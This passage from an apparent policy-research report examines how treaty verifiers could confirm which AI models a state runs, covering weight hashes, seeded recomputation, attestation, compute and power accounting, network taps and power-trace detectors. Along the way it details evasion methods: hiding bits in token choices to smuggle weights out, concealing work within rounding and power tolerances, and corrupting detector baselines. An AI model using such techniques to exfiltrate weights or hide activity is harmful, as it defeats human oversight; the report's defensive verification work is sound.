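| Field | What the operator would declare | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A hash of each version and its adapters, in a standard format | Recognising an exact copy |
| Size | The number of weights and the bits used for each | Estimating how many chips the model needs |
| Origin | Whether the operator trained, bought, downloaded or received it | Asking for a training record or proof of transfer |
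| Parent models | Any models that it was fine-tuned, merged or distilled from | Checking descent, except for distillation |
| Sites | Where copies are kept and which clusters run them | Choosing where to inspect |
| Use and settings | Who uses it, for what, and in which configurations | Testing its behaviour without flagging honest changes |

The verifier could also ask for a sample of the weights, which would let it look for altered copies without holding the whole file. For a model of seven billion weights, Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads 100–300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes, and the stored fingerprint is about 1.5 megabytes. The verifier should choose which weights to sample only after the operator has committed to the file. Otherwise the operator could alter only the weights it knew the verifier would read.

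If an entry records safety tests, the operator would have to show that the tests apply to the model it runs. Scher and Thiergart suggest using secure hardware to check that the weights and code are the same in testing and in use, though they doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a state.

OpenAI's GPT-3 family grew from eight models to at least fifty. McKernon and colleagues propose that a registry should keep one full record for the most capable members of each family. A developer would submit a new record if a version was 20% larger than the previous most capable one, or used 20% more computation or data in training, and would otherwise report only the version's name. This makes sense for a regulator that wants to follow progress, but a thief's altered copy might be no larger than the original and add almost no training. An inventory between rivals would need at least a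 hash for every version that an operator runs, which takes the operator very little effort.

McKernon and colleagues propose that public release should trigger registration, though they accept that a model can leak or cause harm earlier. Internal models are never publicly released, so they need a different trigger. An inventory could require an entry when an operator first uses a model for anything beyond developing and testing it, or first copies it to another site. Versions saved during training could then stay off the list, although Cankaya's draft asks for commitments to those as well.

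Openly published models pose the opposite problem, because there are so many of them. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and an earlier study found that more than 60% of its models had no documented parent. Requiring every state to list every download would be pointless. Anyone can compute the hash of a published file, so a shared public list could cover unaltered copies. States would then declare only the modified versions they run above some agreed scale. The list would also help expose false claims about a model's origin. If a state claimed to have fine-tuned its model from published weights, comparing the two sets of weights could show whether they were related. A claim to have trained the model domestically would need other evidence.

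### Publishing a hash for every snapshot

One proposal would apply some of this to models that companies already sell. A company can change a model while keeping its name, so the model that outside auditors tested may not be the one customers use a month later. Reproducible builds partly solve this problem for ordinary software by letting anyone compile the published source code and check that the result matches the released program.

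Under the proposal, the developer would include a hash in the name of every snapshot (fixed version of the model) it deploys. It would run safety tests inside secure hardware that records the complete transcript. It would also place a file with the same hash in escrow and commit to disclosing it under conditions set in advance. One possible condition is that public models have overtaken the escrowed model on every risk the developer tracks. After disclosure, outsiders could compute the hash and repeat the tests. Until then, cryptographic proofs might show that the committed model produced particular outputs without revealing its weights.

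Escrow is the main attraction for an inventory because a verifier could later run any comparison on the stored weights, including methods invented after the operator's declaration, whereas a hash alone can only identify an exact copy. A state that declared a stolen model under a false origin would risk being found out years later. But this would do little against a state that cared only about the next few months, and it would not cover models that the state never declared. The escrow store would also attract thieves. Rival states would be unlikely to hand their best weights to a foreign custodian, though each might agree to keep a sealed copy on its own territory under joint guard. Even then, the published hash would identify only the stored file, and the verifier would still have to check that the operator's chips were running the same file.

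## Can a verifier confirm that the declared model produced the outputs?

A verifier can check which model an operator is running by rerunning some of its computations. The operator logs the model's inputs and outputs, the verifier picks a few entries at random, and a computer that both sides trust runs the declared model on the same inputs. If the results match, the declared model almost certainly produced the logged outputs. This method, called recomputation, can test whether a declaration is correct but not whether it is complete, because the verifier can pick only from entries the operator has logged.

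Recomputation avoids the main weakness of behavioural tests, which often flagged an honest change of settings as a different model. The operator records the settings for each answer, and the trusted computer reuses them.

### How recomputation works

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A formula generates the random-looking numbers for these picks from a starting number, the seed, so anyone with the same weights, input, settings and seed should get the same output.

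Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use this property to protect a company's model from theft. Adapted to an inventory, their procedure would have five steps:

1. The operator commits to the weights by submitting their hash.
2. While the model runs, the operator logs every input, answer and seed, along with the settings and software version. It regularly sends the verifier a hash of the new entries, so that it can't rewrite them later.
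3. Once the operator has committed to the entries, the verifier picks some at random.
4. The operator reveals those entries to the trusted computer and loads the weights. The computer hashes the file to confirm that it is the declared model.
5. The computer runs the model on the chosen inputs, compares the results with the logged answers and reports only whether they match.

The trusted computer can check a logged answer without generating it again. It reads the input and the logged answer together in one pass, which gives the model's probabilities at every position, and then checks whether the seed would have picked the logged token there. Reading existing text is typically three to ten times faster than generating it. This method also keeps one small difference from affecting the rest of the comparison. If the computer instead regenerated the answer and produced "the cat sat beside" where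 the log has "the cat sat on", everything after that word would differ too.

Without the seed, the check would be much weaker. Some methods have the operator log numbers from inside the model and then test whether the declared model produces the same numbers when it reads the same text. Rinberg and colleagues point out that an operator could write the text by any means, run the declared model over it afterwards, and log the numbers from that run. With a seed, the verifier can also check that the declared model picks each token in the text, and an answer from another model would almost never pass.

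The operator must not choose its own seeds, because it could try many until one gave an answer that suited it. Rinberg and colleagues suggest deriving each seed from a secret key that the operator of the inference server doesn't control.

Recomputation confirms only that the logged code and weights produced the logged answers. Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how to detect code and data that an operator has designed to fool a partial re-run. A verifier would have to inspect the software as well as re-run it. A state that declared a stolen model as its own and logged its use honestly would still pass every recomputation.

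### How many answers to check

The arithmetic is the same as for Shavit's chip inspections. If a share f of the logged answers came from another model and the verifier rechecks n answers, the chance of catching at least one false entry is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

If f is 1% and n is 300, the chance that all 300 checks miss is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of catching the operator. The log's length has almost no effect on this chance as long as the log is much longer than the sample.

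| Share of answers from another model | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

These figures assume that a check always exposes a false entry. If a check works only half the time, the verifier needs about twice as many. The verifier might also want to find more than one bad entry before accusing anyone. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that when 1% of entries are bad, finding 100 of them with 99% confidence takes 12,460 checks.

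A small deployment of a stolen model could be hard to catch this way. Suppose state B's declared model writes 100 million answers a day for the public, while a stolen model writes 1,000 a day for a few dozen engineers. If B logs those 1,000 as the declared model's work, f is 0.001%. With 300 checks a day, the verifier has a 0.3% chance of catching B on any one day and about a 67% chance over a year.

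The verifier can do much better by sampling each server separately. A large model fills most of a server's memory, so B can't easily spread the stolen model's answers across thousands of machines. Nearly every logged answer on the server that runs it would be false, so two or three checks there would probably be enough to detect it. But the total number of checks grows with the number of servers.

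The sample also has to be spread across batches. Servers process many requests at once to save time, and every request in a batch goes through the same model, so if an operator swaps models, the false answers will come in whole batches. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, calculates that 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of detection when 0.1% of records are false, and estimates the compute for this as 50 batches of 64 requests. Checking 50 whole batches would catch a swap at that rate only about 5% of the time. Checking one request from each of 3,200 batches would restore the 96%, and should take about the same compute, since Cankaya found that the contents of the other requests in a batch don't affect the result.

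### Why the same computation can give different answers

Computers round numbers, and the order of a sum affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that depends on how they divide the work.

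These differences in the probabilities are tiny and rarely matter, but they can change which token is chosen when the random choice falls close to the boundary between two tokens. In experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, this could happen at about 2% of tokens. A verifier that required an exact match would therefore accuse honest operators, so most methods allow some tolerance.

A dishonest operator can exploit the verifier's tolerance for rounding differences. Where two tokens are both acceptable, it can choose between them to send one bit of a secret message, a technique known as steganography. It might also alter the software or add an undeclared request to a batch, and blame any resulting difference on rounding.

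The tolerance probably does less harm for checking an inventory, because using a different model usually changes the outputs far more than rounding does. Rinberg and colleagues cite a parallel study, by several of the same researchers, that distinguished a 4-bit copy of a model from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Two tokens were enough when the operator also logged compressed numbers from inside the model. Exact matching is more valuable for ruling out hidden messages and hidden work than for identifying which model ran.

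### Slowing theft through a model's own answers

Rinberg and colleagues worry about an intruder who controls a company's inference server and smuggles the weights out in ordinary answers to an accomplice posing as a customer. If nobody checks the answers, the intruder can choose any token, and each token from a vocabulary of about 130,000 can carry 17 bits. If the company checks a random sample of answers, the intruder must keep to tokens that the model might have produced when run correctly. If it has a choice of two tokens at only 2% of positions, it can send about 0.02 bits per token, roughly a thousandth as much.

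The researchers measured this on four published models with between 3 and 30 billion weights. Each model answered 500 real user prompts in up to 500 tokens each. For every token, they estimated how likely an honest server was to have produced it from the recorded seed. They treated unlikely tokens as suspicious, and as dangerous if the model had also ranked them low. They also counted how many tokens the check would have accepted at each position, which limits how much any intruder could send, whatever code it used.

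For the largest model, the limit was under 0.5% of what an unchecked intruder could send. A one-terabyte model that would otherwise leak in about a day, through a terabyte of daily traffic, would take more than 200 days. More generally, the paper estimates that leaks would be slowed at least a hundredfold. The false alarm rate is less clear, because it is given as below 1% in the abstract but as 0.01% in the list of contributions. At 1% per token, a typical 500-token answer would contain about five false alarms, so the company would have to combine evidence from many tokens, and the paper leaves open how to do this.

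The result depends on several assumptions:

- The computer that does the checking is honest and secure.
- The log contains every message that leaves the server, and nobody can alter it.
- The intruder can't predict or influence which entries the company will check.
- The intruder can't choose the seeds.
- The intruder has no other way out, such as a stolen disk, a staff laptop or signals hidden in the timing of answers.

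These assumptions are reasonable for a company guarding its own model, since it owns the log and the checking computer. Under a treaty, the suspect owns both. The verifier can choose the sample and contribute to the seeds, and the two sides could build the checking computer together, but a complete log is harder to guarantee. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could evade their check by sending outputs that never enter the log. The verifier would need other ways to find unlogged work, such as network taps and compute accounting.

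For an inventory, the method is mainly useful before a theft. It slows one way of stealing the weights and gives the owner time to notice, but it can't find a copy that has already been stolen.

### Matching every bit

Cankaya argues that most of the apparent randomness is predictable. The order in which a chip adds numbers depends on its design, on the software, and on the size and shape of the calculation, which changes with the number of requests in the batch. If these stay the same, the rounding errors should too. The exception is a type of software routine that lets parallel parts of a chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

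Cankaya tested whether repeated runs give the same results, using unmodified versions of two common inference programs on rented NVIDIA chips and models that included versions of Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. When the conditions stayed the same, repeated runs matched exactly, even on different physical chips of the same type. The only exceptions were some compressed models, including Kimi-K2-Thinking, a successor to the trillion-weight Kimi K2. These exceptions matter because small secret deployments are likely to use compressed models. For another compressed model, however, the problem disappeared when Cankaya switched routines. An agreement could require operators to use routines that always add in the same order.

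To repeat an answer exactly, the verifier needs the operator to record five things:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the compressed format that the chips used
- how the operator divided the model among chips
- the software versions, including any custom code
- the number of requests in the batch at each step

Only the batch size changes constantly, and recording it adds one whole number per step. The operator can also log a hash of the model's internal values at the end of a long answer. Nearly any change earlier in the calculation would alter that hash, so the verifier can run a pass-or-fail check. The verifier would also need to check the seeds, because Rinberg and colleagues' warning about text written by other means still applies.

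Cankaya then wrote a program that imitates the AI chips' rounding on ordinary processors. It reproduces the order in which each type of chip adds numbers and uses lookup tables for functions that the chips only approximate. Cankaya built one 4-gigabyte table by testing every possible input on a real chip. The program reproduced every bit of the output of one part of the Qwen3-4B model on four NVIDIA chips, the A100, L40, L40S and H100. On the A100, it also matched all 71 million values in the more complicated attention part, and a run through the whole model on short inputs.

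Those results cover a small model. Most leading models use a mixture of experts, in which only part of the model handles each token. The program can't yet imitate these models, although Cankaya expects the extension to need no new kinds of arithmetic. The program also covers only inference on NVIDIA chips. On the H100, with inputs of 100 tokens, 37.9% of the values in one step were wrong because NVIDIA's library had switched to a secret routine.

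The method can also miss undeclared requests. When Cankaya's test models read inputs of more than about 4,000 tokens, batch size stopped affecting the results, so an undeclared request in such a batch would leave no trace in the declared answers. Some newer software deliberately gives the same answer whatever the batch size, which removes the trace altogether. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require operators to use software whose answers still vary with batch size.

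Recomputing a sample of requests looks manageable. Cankaya estimates that three large server processors could recompute 3,200 typical requests in a day for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Imitating the chips' rounding would require at least ten times as many processors. Much longer conversations and ten times as many samples would bring the total to a few thousand processors, which is still small next to the computing power of a country's AI industry.

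### Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

Recomputation needs a trusted computer that holds the operator's weights. Two other approaches try to do without one.

With attestation, the operator's own chips provide signed evidence of what they are running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works on current hardware. When a server starts up, its security hardware measures the software that it loads and signs the result. The verifier traces the signature back to the manufacturer and so learns which software the server loaded. To support an inventory, that software would also have to hash the model's weights and include the hash in its report.

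Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured how much throughput a server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips loses when it runs models in this protected mode. The loss was 1–3% with good configuration and 30–40% with standard software, mostly because of settings that the operator could change. They didn't test whether the protection holds against an attacker.

With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator supplies a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced a given answer from a given input. Anyone can check it without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker. However, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that producing the proof takes thousands of times as much computation as running the model, and up to 15 minutes per token for a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving a 600-token answer would take more than six days.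 A verifier could ask for proofs of only a random sample of answers, but 300 answers of that length would still take about five years of machine time, and leading models are much bigger.

Ansari rates how close these methods are to use, based on what four major providers offer:

| Method | What the verifier relies on | Cost | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation of the software and model | Chip maker and its signing keys | About 1–3% of throughput when well configured | Near-term: two to three years |
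| A signed certificate for each answer | Chip maker and its signing keys | Unclear, since no provider offers it | Needs research: five to ten years |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Mathematics | Thousands of times the cost of running the model | Needs research: five to ten years |

Ansari thinks the technology for attestation is ready but providers have not built it into the services they sell. These ratings assume a provider that cooperates. Ansari finds no mechanism adequate against a state that runs its own computers, and gives only three a partial rating: attestation, limits on how much each customer can use, and signatures on the actions a model takes through other software. Ansari rates certificates and zero-knowledge proofs as inadequate, largely because nobody sells either.

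Attestation gets a partial rating because a state might obtain the manufacturer's keys or compromise the system that checks them. Ansari's list omits recomputation, presumably because the list covers features that providers sell to customers, who don't have the weights.

Jin and colleagues combine attestation with recomputation so that a customer can check a model without seeing its weights. The provider runs the model on ordinary AI chips and commits to the values passed between groups of layers. The customer picks a group at random, and a protected area inside one of the provider's processors recomputes it, so only one group has to fit in the protected memory at a time. They allow for small rounding differences. They also assume that nobody can break into the protected area, and a state with physical control of the machine has the best chance of doing so.

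### When neither side trusts the other's chips

The strongest objection to attestation between rivals is that it requires trusting whoever made the chips. China and the United States each have little reason to believe a signature from a chip the other made. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe problems with relying on security features inside chips, and they warn that states might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough.

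Baker and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to make the chips easier to inspect by publishing the designs of their security features, so that both sides can examine them, and then scanning finished chips to check that they match. This would take years to reach the main AI chips. The second is to leave those chips untrusted and do the checking on a small separate cluster that both sides vet and guard.

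Recomputation fits that arrangement. Because Cankaya's program runs on ordinary processors, neither side needs AI chips from the other. Each could bring its own computer to the operator's site, and both computers would have to produce the same hash as the operator's log. Because the match must be exact, any disagreement between the two computers shows that one of them is faulty or rigged, and the two sides can repeat the calculation on a third. If rounding were unpredictable, they would argue about how large a mismatch to accept.

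The operator also needs protection, because the checking computer holds the operator's model weights. Rinberg and colleagues propose letting such a computer send out almost nothing except its verdict, which would make stealing a model that way very slow. The two sides would also want to wipe or destroy the computer's storage after each inspection.

The verifier still has to know how the operator's chips round numbers. It can buy and test NVIDIA's chips, and other researchers have already studied AMD's, but Cankaya's work doesn't cover Chinese ones. A state that used its own chips would have to supply samples. It would have some reason to supply genuine ones, because false samples would make its honest answers fail the check.

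If that proves impossible, a verifier can repeat the work on different chips and accept some noise. When Cankaya compared results from an A100 and an H100, changing the compression format still made 21 to 27 times as much difference as changing the chip. A change in batch size was undetectable. So a verifier using its own hardware could probably confirm which model wrote an answer, but it would miss extra requests the operator slipped into a batch.

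## Can a verifier rule out undeclared work on declared chips?

Recomputation can't detect a stolen model that a state runs on known chips and keeps out of the log. To rule this out, the verifier has to show that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. Researchers have proposed adding up chip time, metering power, recording network traffic and checking what the chips hold in memory. They developed most of these methods to find hidden training, which can use thousands of chips. A hidden copy of a finished model may run on only eight, and none of the studies below tests whether its method would find such a copy.

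### Adding up chip-hours

Compute accounting compares the chip time an operator declares with the time its chips were available. Suppose a verifier audits a data centre with 10,000 chips over a 30-day month. The chips were available for 7.2 million chip-hours (10,000 chips × 720 hours). The operator declares which jobs ran, on which chips and for how long, and when each chip was idle. The declared hours, including idle time, should add up to 7.2 million.

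The hard part is checking that each job needed the time the operator claims for it. If the operator declares 60 minutes for a batch of requests that could have run in 58, the server had two minutes for other work. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for declared jobs that run more slowly than they should, chips that draw more power than those jobs need, and physical signals that don't fit the declaration. For this, the verifier must predict a job's speed and power draw on a given cluster, which they list as an open research problem.

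If the verifier's estimates could be off by 3%, it can't account for up to 216,000 chip-hours a month, the equivalent of 300 chips running continuously. Over three months, that comes to 648,000 chip-hours. A training run that keeps 30,000 chips busy for 90 days uses 64.8 million, so the operator could have secretly done 1% of that run and would need almost 25 years to finish it at that rate. But the same 300 chips could continuously run 37 copies of a model that needs eight chips per copy.

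| Error in the accounts | Chips that could be doing undeclared work | Copies of an eight-chip model | Share of the training run done in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 300 | 37 | 1% |
| 1% | 100 | 12 | 0.33% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1 | 0.03% |

A margin of error that is tolerable for a limit on large training runs may be far too wide for an inventory. Detecting a single eight-chip server among 10,000 chips would require accounts accurate to 0.08%. An inventory meant to reveal stolen models can't allow much undeclared computing, whereas Baker and colleagues think that monitoring chips from the outside suits agreements that can allow a small share of it.

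The verifier could make undeclared work harder to hide by accounting for each server separately. With a 3% margin on one total for the whole building, the operator can hide 37 of the 1,250 servers doing only undeclared work. With a 3% margin on each server, it would have to spread that work across all of them, at about 43 minutes a day each, and keep loading and unloading the hidden model. Separate accounting would require more sensors, though. Baker and colleagues estimate that small margins might require a device for every AI chip, which means making and installing millions of them, while one per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

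### How much work a power meter can miss

Every operation a chip performs uses energy, so a verifier can check an operator's declarations against power use. The verifier can put its own meter on the power cable, where the operator's software can't alter the reading. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, estimates that 10,000 H100-class chips draw about 10 megawatts. An eight-chip server would account for about 8 kilowatts of that, so a meter for the whole building is unlikely to reveal undeclared work on a single server.

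Even a meter on a single chip gives an ambiguous reading, because a few high-energy operations can use as much energy as many low-energy ones. Multiplying short numbers takes less energy than multiplying long ones, and multiplying zeros takes less than multiplying most other values.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work this ambiguity allows. They imagine an operator that does its declared work with as little energy as possible and spends the savings on hidden work, so that the total still looks like an honest but expensive job. As a share of the chip's capacity, the most it could hide is

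β = (h × (r_high − r_low) + o) / r_hidden

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy a declared operation can take, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation can take. The term o is the uncertainty in the chip's non-computing power draw, divided by its peak operation rate. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

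The researchers measured these quantities on NVIDIA's A100 chip. Declared operations took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, hidden ones took as little as 0.51, and o came to about 0.13. The worst case occurs when the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity:

β = (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.13) / 0.51 ≈ 1.16

A cheater could therefore hide more work than the chip could do in the whole period at its declared settings. This is possible because the hidden work uses numbers with fewer bits, which the chip processes twice as fast. This is an upper limit that assumes every condition favours the cheater. In a test on a real chip, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of its capacity without using more energy than an honest run.

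They then worked out how far the limit would fall if the verifier knew more. Each row of this table adds an assumption to those above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The power reading, and the number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy the declared work should take, from re-running it | 34% |
| Hidden work takes at least as much energy per operation as a small real language model | 7.1% |
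| The chip is warm and loaded throughout | 5.9% |
| The chip's non-computing power, from a trusted sensor | 3.0% |

Re-running the declared work helps this much only if the verifier knows how fast the operator's chip was running. No deployable method can establish that yet, and until one can, the limit stays near 100%. The verifier might eventually measure the speed with an antenna beside the rack, because circuits emit radio waves at the frequency at which they switch.

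The assumption about real language models is reasonable for an inventory, since a hidden copy of a stolen model would do useful work, but the researchers measured only two versions of part of one small model. They also considered assuming that hidden work uses the longer number format common in training. That wouldn't hold for a stolen model, because operators often compress finished models to run them.

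At the chip's top speed, hidden work worth 5.9% of capacity would take up about 3% of its time. So the 3% margin in the worked example is close to what power readings could support in conditions almost entirely favourable to the verifier. Kimpson and colleagues tested only one type of chip, took readings from the chip's own energy counter rather than an outside meter, and don't know how to extend the limit from one chip to a whole data centre. Their test jobs also relied mainly on arithmetic, and the results might differ for a model writing text, which spends much of its energy moving data from memory.

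### Recording what goes in and out

An operator that runs a hidden model has to send it questions and get its answers back. Baker and colleagues propose network taps, devices that record the data passing along a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya and four co-authors, describes a design that would put such devices on every link between a data centre's AI chips and the outside world.

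The verifier receives only hashes of the traffic, as in Cankaya's allowlist draft, and later picks some for the operator to open. If the operator can't produce the matching messages, or if recomputation shows that the declared work doesn't explain them, the verifier has evidence of undeclared work.

Each side might worry that the other's equipment contains a secret channel, so the design uses optical splitters to send each side a copy of the light in a fibre. Both can then check the device's work, and neither can interfere with the other's copy. An operator could also hide information in spare fields of the message headers, so the device overwrites them with random numbers that both sides helped to generate. It releases messages on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry a signal. Nobody has built the complete device, but according to the paper, a demonstration should need only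 a small team of engineers for a few months.

These taps are meant to stop the results of hidden computation from leaving the building, not to detect the computation itself. Keeping results in is much harder for inference than for training, because a training run produces a file of perhaps a terabyte, while an answer from a stolen model may be a few hundred words.

The paper estimates that even after a verifier recomputes the declared output, each token could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information, because the check has to tolerate small rounding differences. At that rate, 200,000 chips each writing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. With 10,000 chips, the leak would be 2 million bits a second. At 17 bits per token, the operator could send out more than 100,000 tokens of hidden answers every second,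 far more than a few dozen engineers could read.

These worst-case figures assume that every chip is busy and that the operator controls all the output. They also depend on how much rounding error the verifier tolerates. If the verifier could reproduce each answer exactly, as Cankaya's other work suggests it often can, this channel would nearly close. Faked hardware failures are another channel, but the paper estimates that they would carry only about 1,000 bits (some 60 tokens) a day, even in the larger data centre. Exact recomputation would therefore make the taps much more useful for an inventory.

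An operator who wants to run a stolen model also has to get its weights into the building. A terabyte of weights sent over the network would pass through the device and leave hashes that the operator might have to explain. But the design doesn't limit what an operator can hide in incoming data, because customers may send any text or files. The weights could also have arrived before the taps were in place, or someone could carry them in on a disk, so the scheme depends on guards who control what people bring in.

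Taps inside the data centre would record more. Training a large model on thousands of chips requires them to exchange data constantly, and taps between servers would record this. But a model that fits on one server exchanges almost nothing with other servers except questions and answers. To observe its computation, the verifier would have to tap the connections between chips inside the server. Baker and colleagues say this would require redesigning or modifying proprietary hardware, some of which manufacturers package together with the chips.

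### Checking what is in memory

A verifier could rule out a hidden model on a chip if it knew that the chip's memory contained only registered weights and the text the declared model was working on. Spare memory makes this hard to establish. An eight-chip H200 server running a declared trillion-weight model has about 128 GB left over, which could hold a hidden model of 200 billion weights compressed to half a byte each.

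One solution would be to fill the spare memory with random data and check that it stays there. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, describe a test that could do the checking:

1. The verifier loads a large block of random data into the chip's memory. Because it is random, the operator can't compress it to make room for something else.
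2. At a random moment, the verifier sends the chip a fresh number.
3. The chip combines that number with the stored data in a calculation that jumps around the block unpredictably, and returns a hash.
4. The verifier checks both the hash and how long the chip took to produce it.

If the operator has moved the block elsewhere, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection, so the answer arrives late by roughly the size of the block divided by the speed of that connection. The test doesn't rely on the chip's own security hardware, which is a considerable advantage when rivals don't trust each other's chips.

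Monfared and colleagues designed the test to show that a particular block of data is in memory, so it doesn't reveal what the rest of the memory contains. The verifier can't fill all of the memory, because a working server needs spare room for the text its model is processing, and the amount changes with every request. The researchers also accept that another chip of the same type could answer for the one under test. A verifier would probably need to test many chips at the same moment, so that none was free to stand in for another.

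The same researchers found that an older NVIDIA chip, the T4, took longer to solve a different kind of puzzle when it was also running a language model, and longer still when the model was larger. This kind of test could show that a supposedly idle chip is busy, but it can't identify the model.

A more direct check would copy memory at random moments, much as Shavit proposed for training, and match it against the registered weights. Cankaya's draft anticipates this use of memory images, alongside network traffic, and lists wiping the memory as a further defence. Copying memory exposes the operator's model, so the two sides would need the same sort of guarded computer as for recomputation.

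### Spotting training from a chip's electrical signals

A verifier can estimate only roughly how much work a chip did from its total energy use, but may be able to tell what kind of work it was from how its power use changes from moment to moment. In each training step, the chip runs the model on some data, works out how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. Inference involves only running the model. The chip briefly draws noticeably less power during the update because it spends most of that time moving data to and from memory.

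Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, looked for this pattern with a probe clamped around the power cable of one H200. They recorded the current ten million times a second, in five-second samples, while the chip trained or ran 17 published models with 4 to 21 billion weights and did 25 other kinds of work. On models it hadn't seen, their detector correctly distinguished training, inference and non-AI work 97% of the time.

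They then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28–69%. They tested the detector on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught three of the four disguises at least 99% of the time. It caught the hardest one 48–88% of the time, depending on the model, but at least 98% of the time when they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power during the update.

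Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used simpler data that NVIDIA chips already report once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Across 1,404 runs and nine types of chip, their detector distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. About 3% of non-training work triggered a false alarm. Against the most difficult disguises, accuracy was 43–87%. The method adds almost no overhead, but the readings pass through software that the operator controls. Against a state, it would need protected hardware to prevent faked readings.

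*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same three researchers who calculated the power limits, applies a similar idea to a whole building. They looked for training in simulated power readings that also contained inference and smaller jobs.

All this research is useful for enforcing a limit on training, but even a perfect detector of this kind would label a stolen model's workload as inference and raise no alarm.

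### Flagging anything that isn't declared

A detector could instead be trained only on the declared work and flag anything that looks different. It would need no examples of cheating. To evade it, an operator would have to make hidden work resemble the declared work, which is harder than making it look unlike training. Scher and Thiergart suggested this approach in 2024, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test of it.

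Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 and made 62 recordings totaling 23.4 hours. The declared work consisted of a model reading prompts, the same model writing answers, and the chip sitting idle. Kimpson trained a detector on one set of recordings of this work and used a second set, made on a different day, to set the threshold for flagging a signal as unusual. The detector examined the current in five-second samples and raised an alarm when it flagged three out of five consecutive samples.

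The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the samples that contained hidden training, even though it had been given no examples of training. Kimpson hid the training in five ways, including running it alongside inference and altering its rhythm. In recordings from a separate day, Kimpson inserted 188 episodes of training, some as short as five seconds, into periods of inference. The detector detected all of them, typically 3.0 seconds after the training began.

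The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The chip spent less than half an hour writing answers, which is the work an operator would mostly declare. The detector raised no false alarms in that time, but the period is so short that the true rate could still be as high as six an hour. Even one alarm every 8.8 hours would add up to more than 1,100 an hour across 10,000 chips, so the verifier would need a quick follow-up, such as recomputing the work that the chip had logged in the same few seconds. An alarm shows only that the chip did something unlike the declared work. When Kimpson ran ordinary non-AI programs that weren't on the declaration, the detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time.

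### When the reference recordings are wrong

The verifier has to record the declared work on the operator's own chips, so the result depends on what those chips were doing at the time. Kimpson tested several ways the recordings could be incomplete or corrupt.

Some omissions from the recordings set off so many alarms that inspectors would quickly see that something was wrong. When Kimpson left out prompt-reading, the detector flagged all of it. When the recordings contained only the writing of answers, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle.

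Other mistakes had no visible symptoms. In one test, Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings used to train the detector on normal activity but included it in those used to set the alarm level. The idle chip looked so unusual that the alarm level ended up above the signals of hidden training. The detector missed all 188 episodes of hidden training, but it appeared to work perfectly because it raised no alarms on declared work.

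An operator could cause the same kind of silent failure on purpose by training a model while the verifier made its recordings. If the recordings used to teach the detector included this training, the detector learned to treat training as normal. If the recordings used to set the alarm level included it, the level rose and the detector missed the best-hidden training. In both cases, the corrupted detector raised fewer alarms on declared work than one built from clean recordings, or none at all.

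Kimpson mainly advises inspectors to watch the recordings being made and ensure that the operator can't run anything else at the time. Inspectors should also run known training to check that the detector responds. This test exposed the detector that had missed everything, since it flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. The test would not have exposed a detector with a slightly raised alarm level, which still caught ordinary training but missed the disguised kind. The test runs therefore have to resemble the hidden work the verifier is worried about.

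Baker and colleagues suggest recording the declared work on the verifier's own chips instead. The operator couldn't corrupt those recordings, but the recordings would have to closely match the signals from the operator's chips. Some evidence suggests they could. Kimpson and colleagues found that energy use differed by only 2–3% between A100 chips of the same type, and Rahman and Tajdari's detectors were usually more than 90% accurate when moved from one type of data-centre chip to another. But the signals change over time. When Kimpson and colleagues based a detector on a few minutes of recordings from one day, it wrongly flagged 29% of the same model's work on other days.

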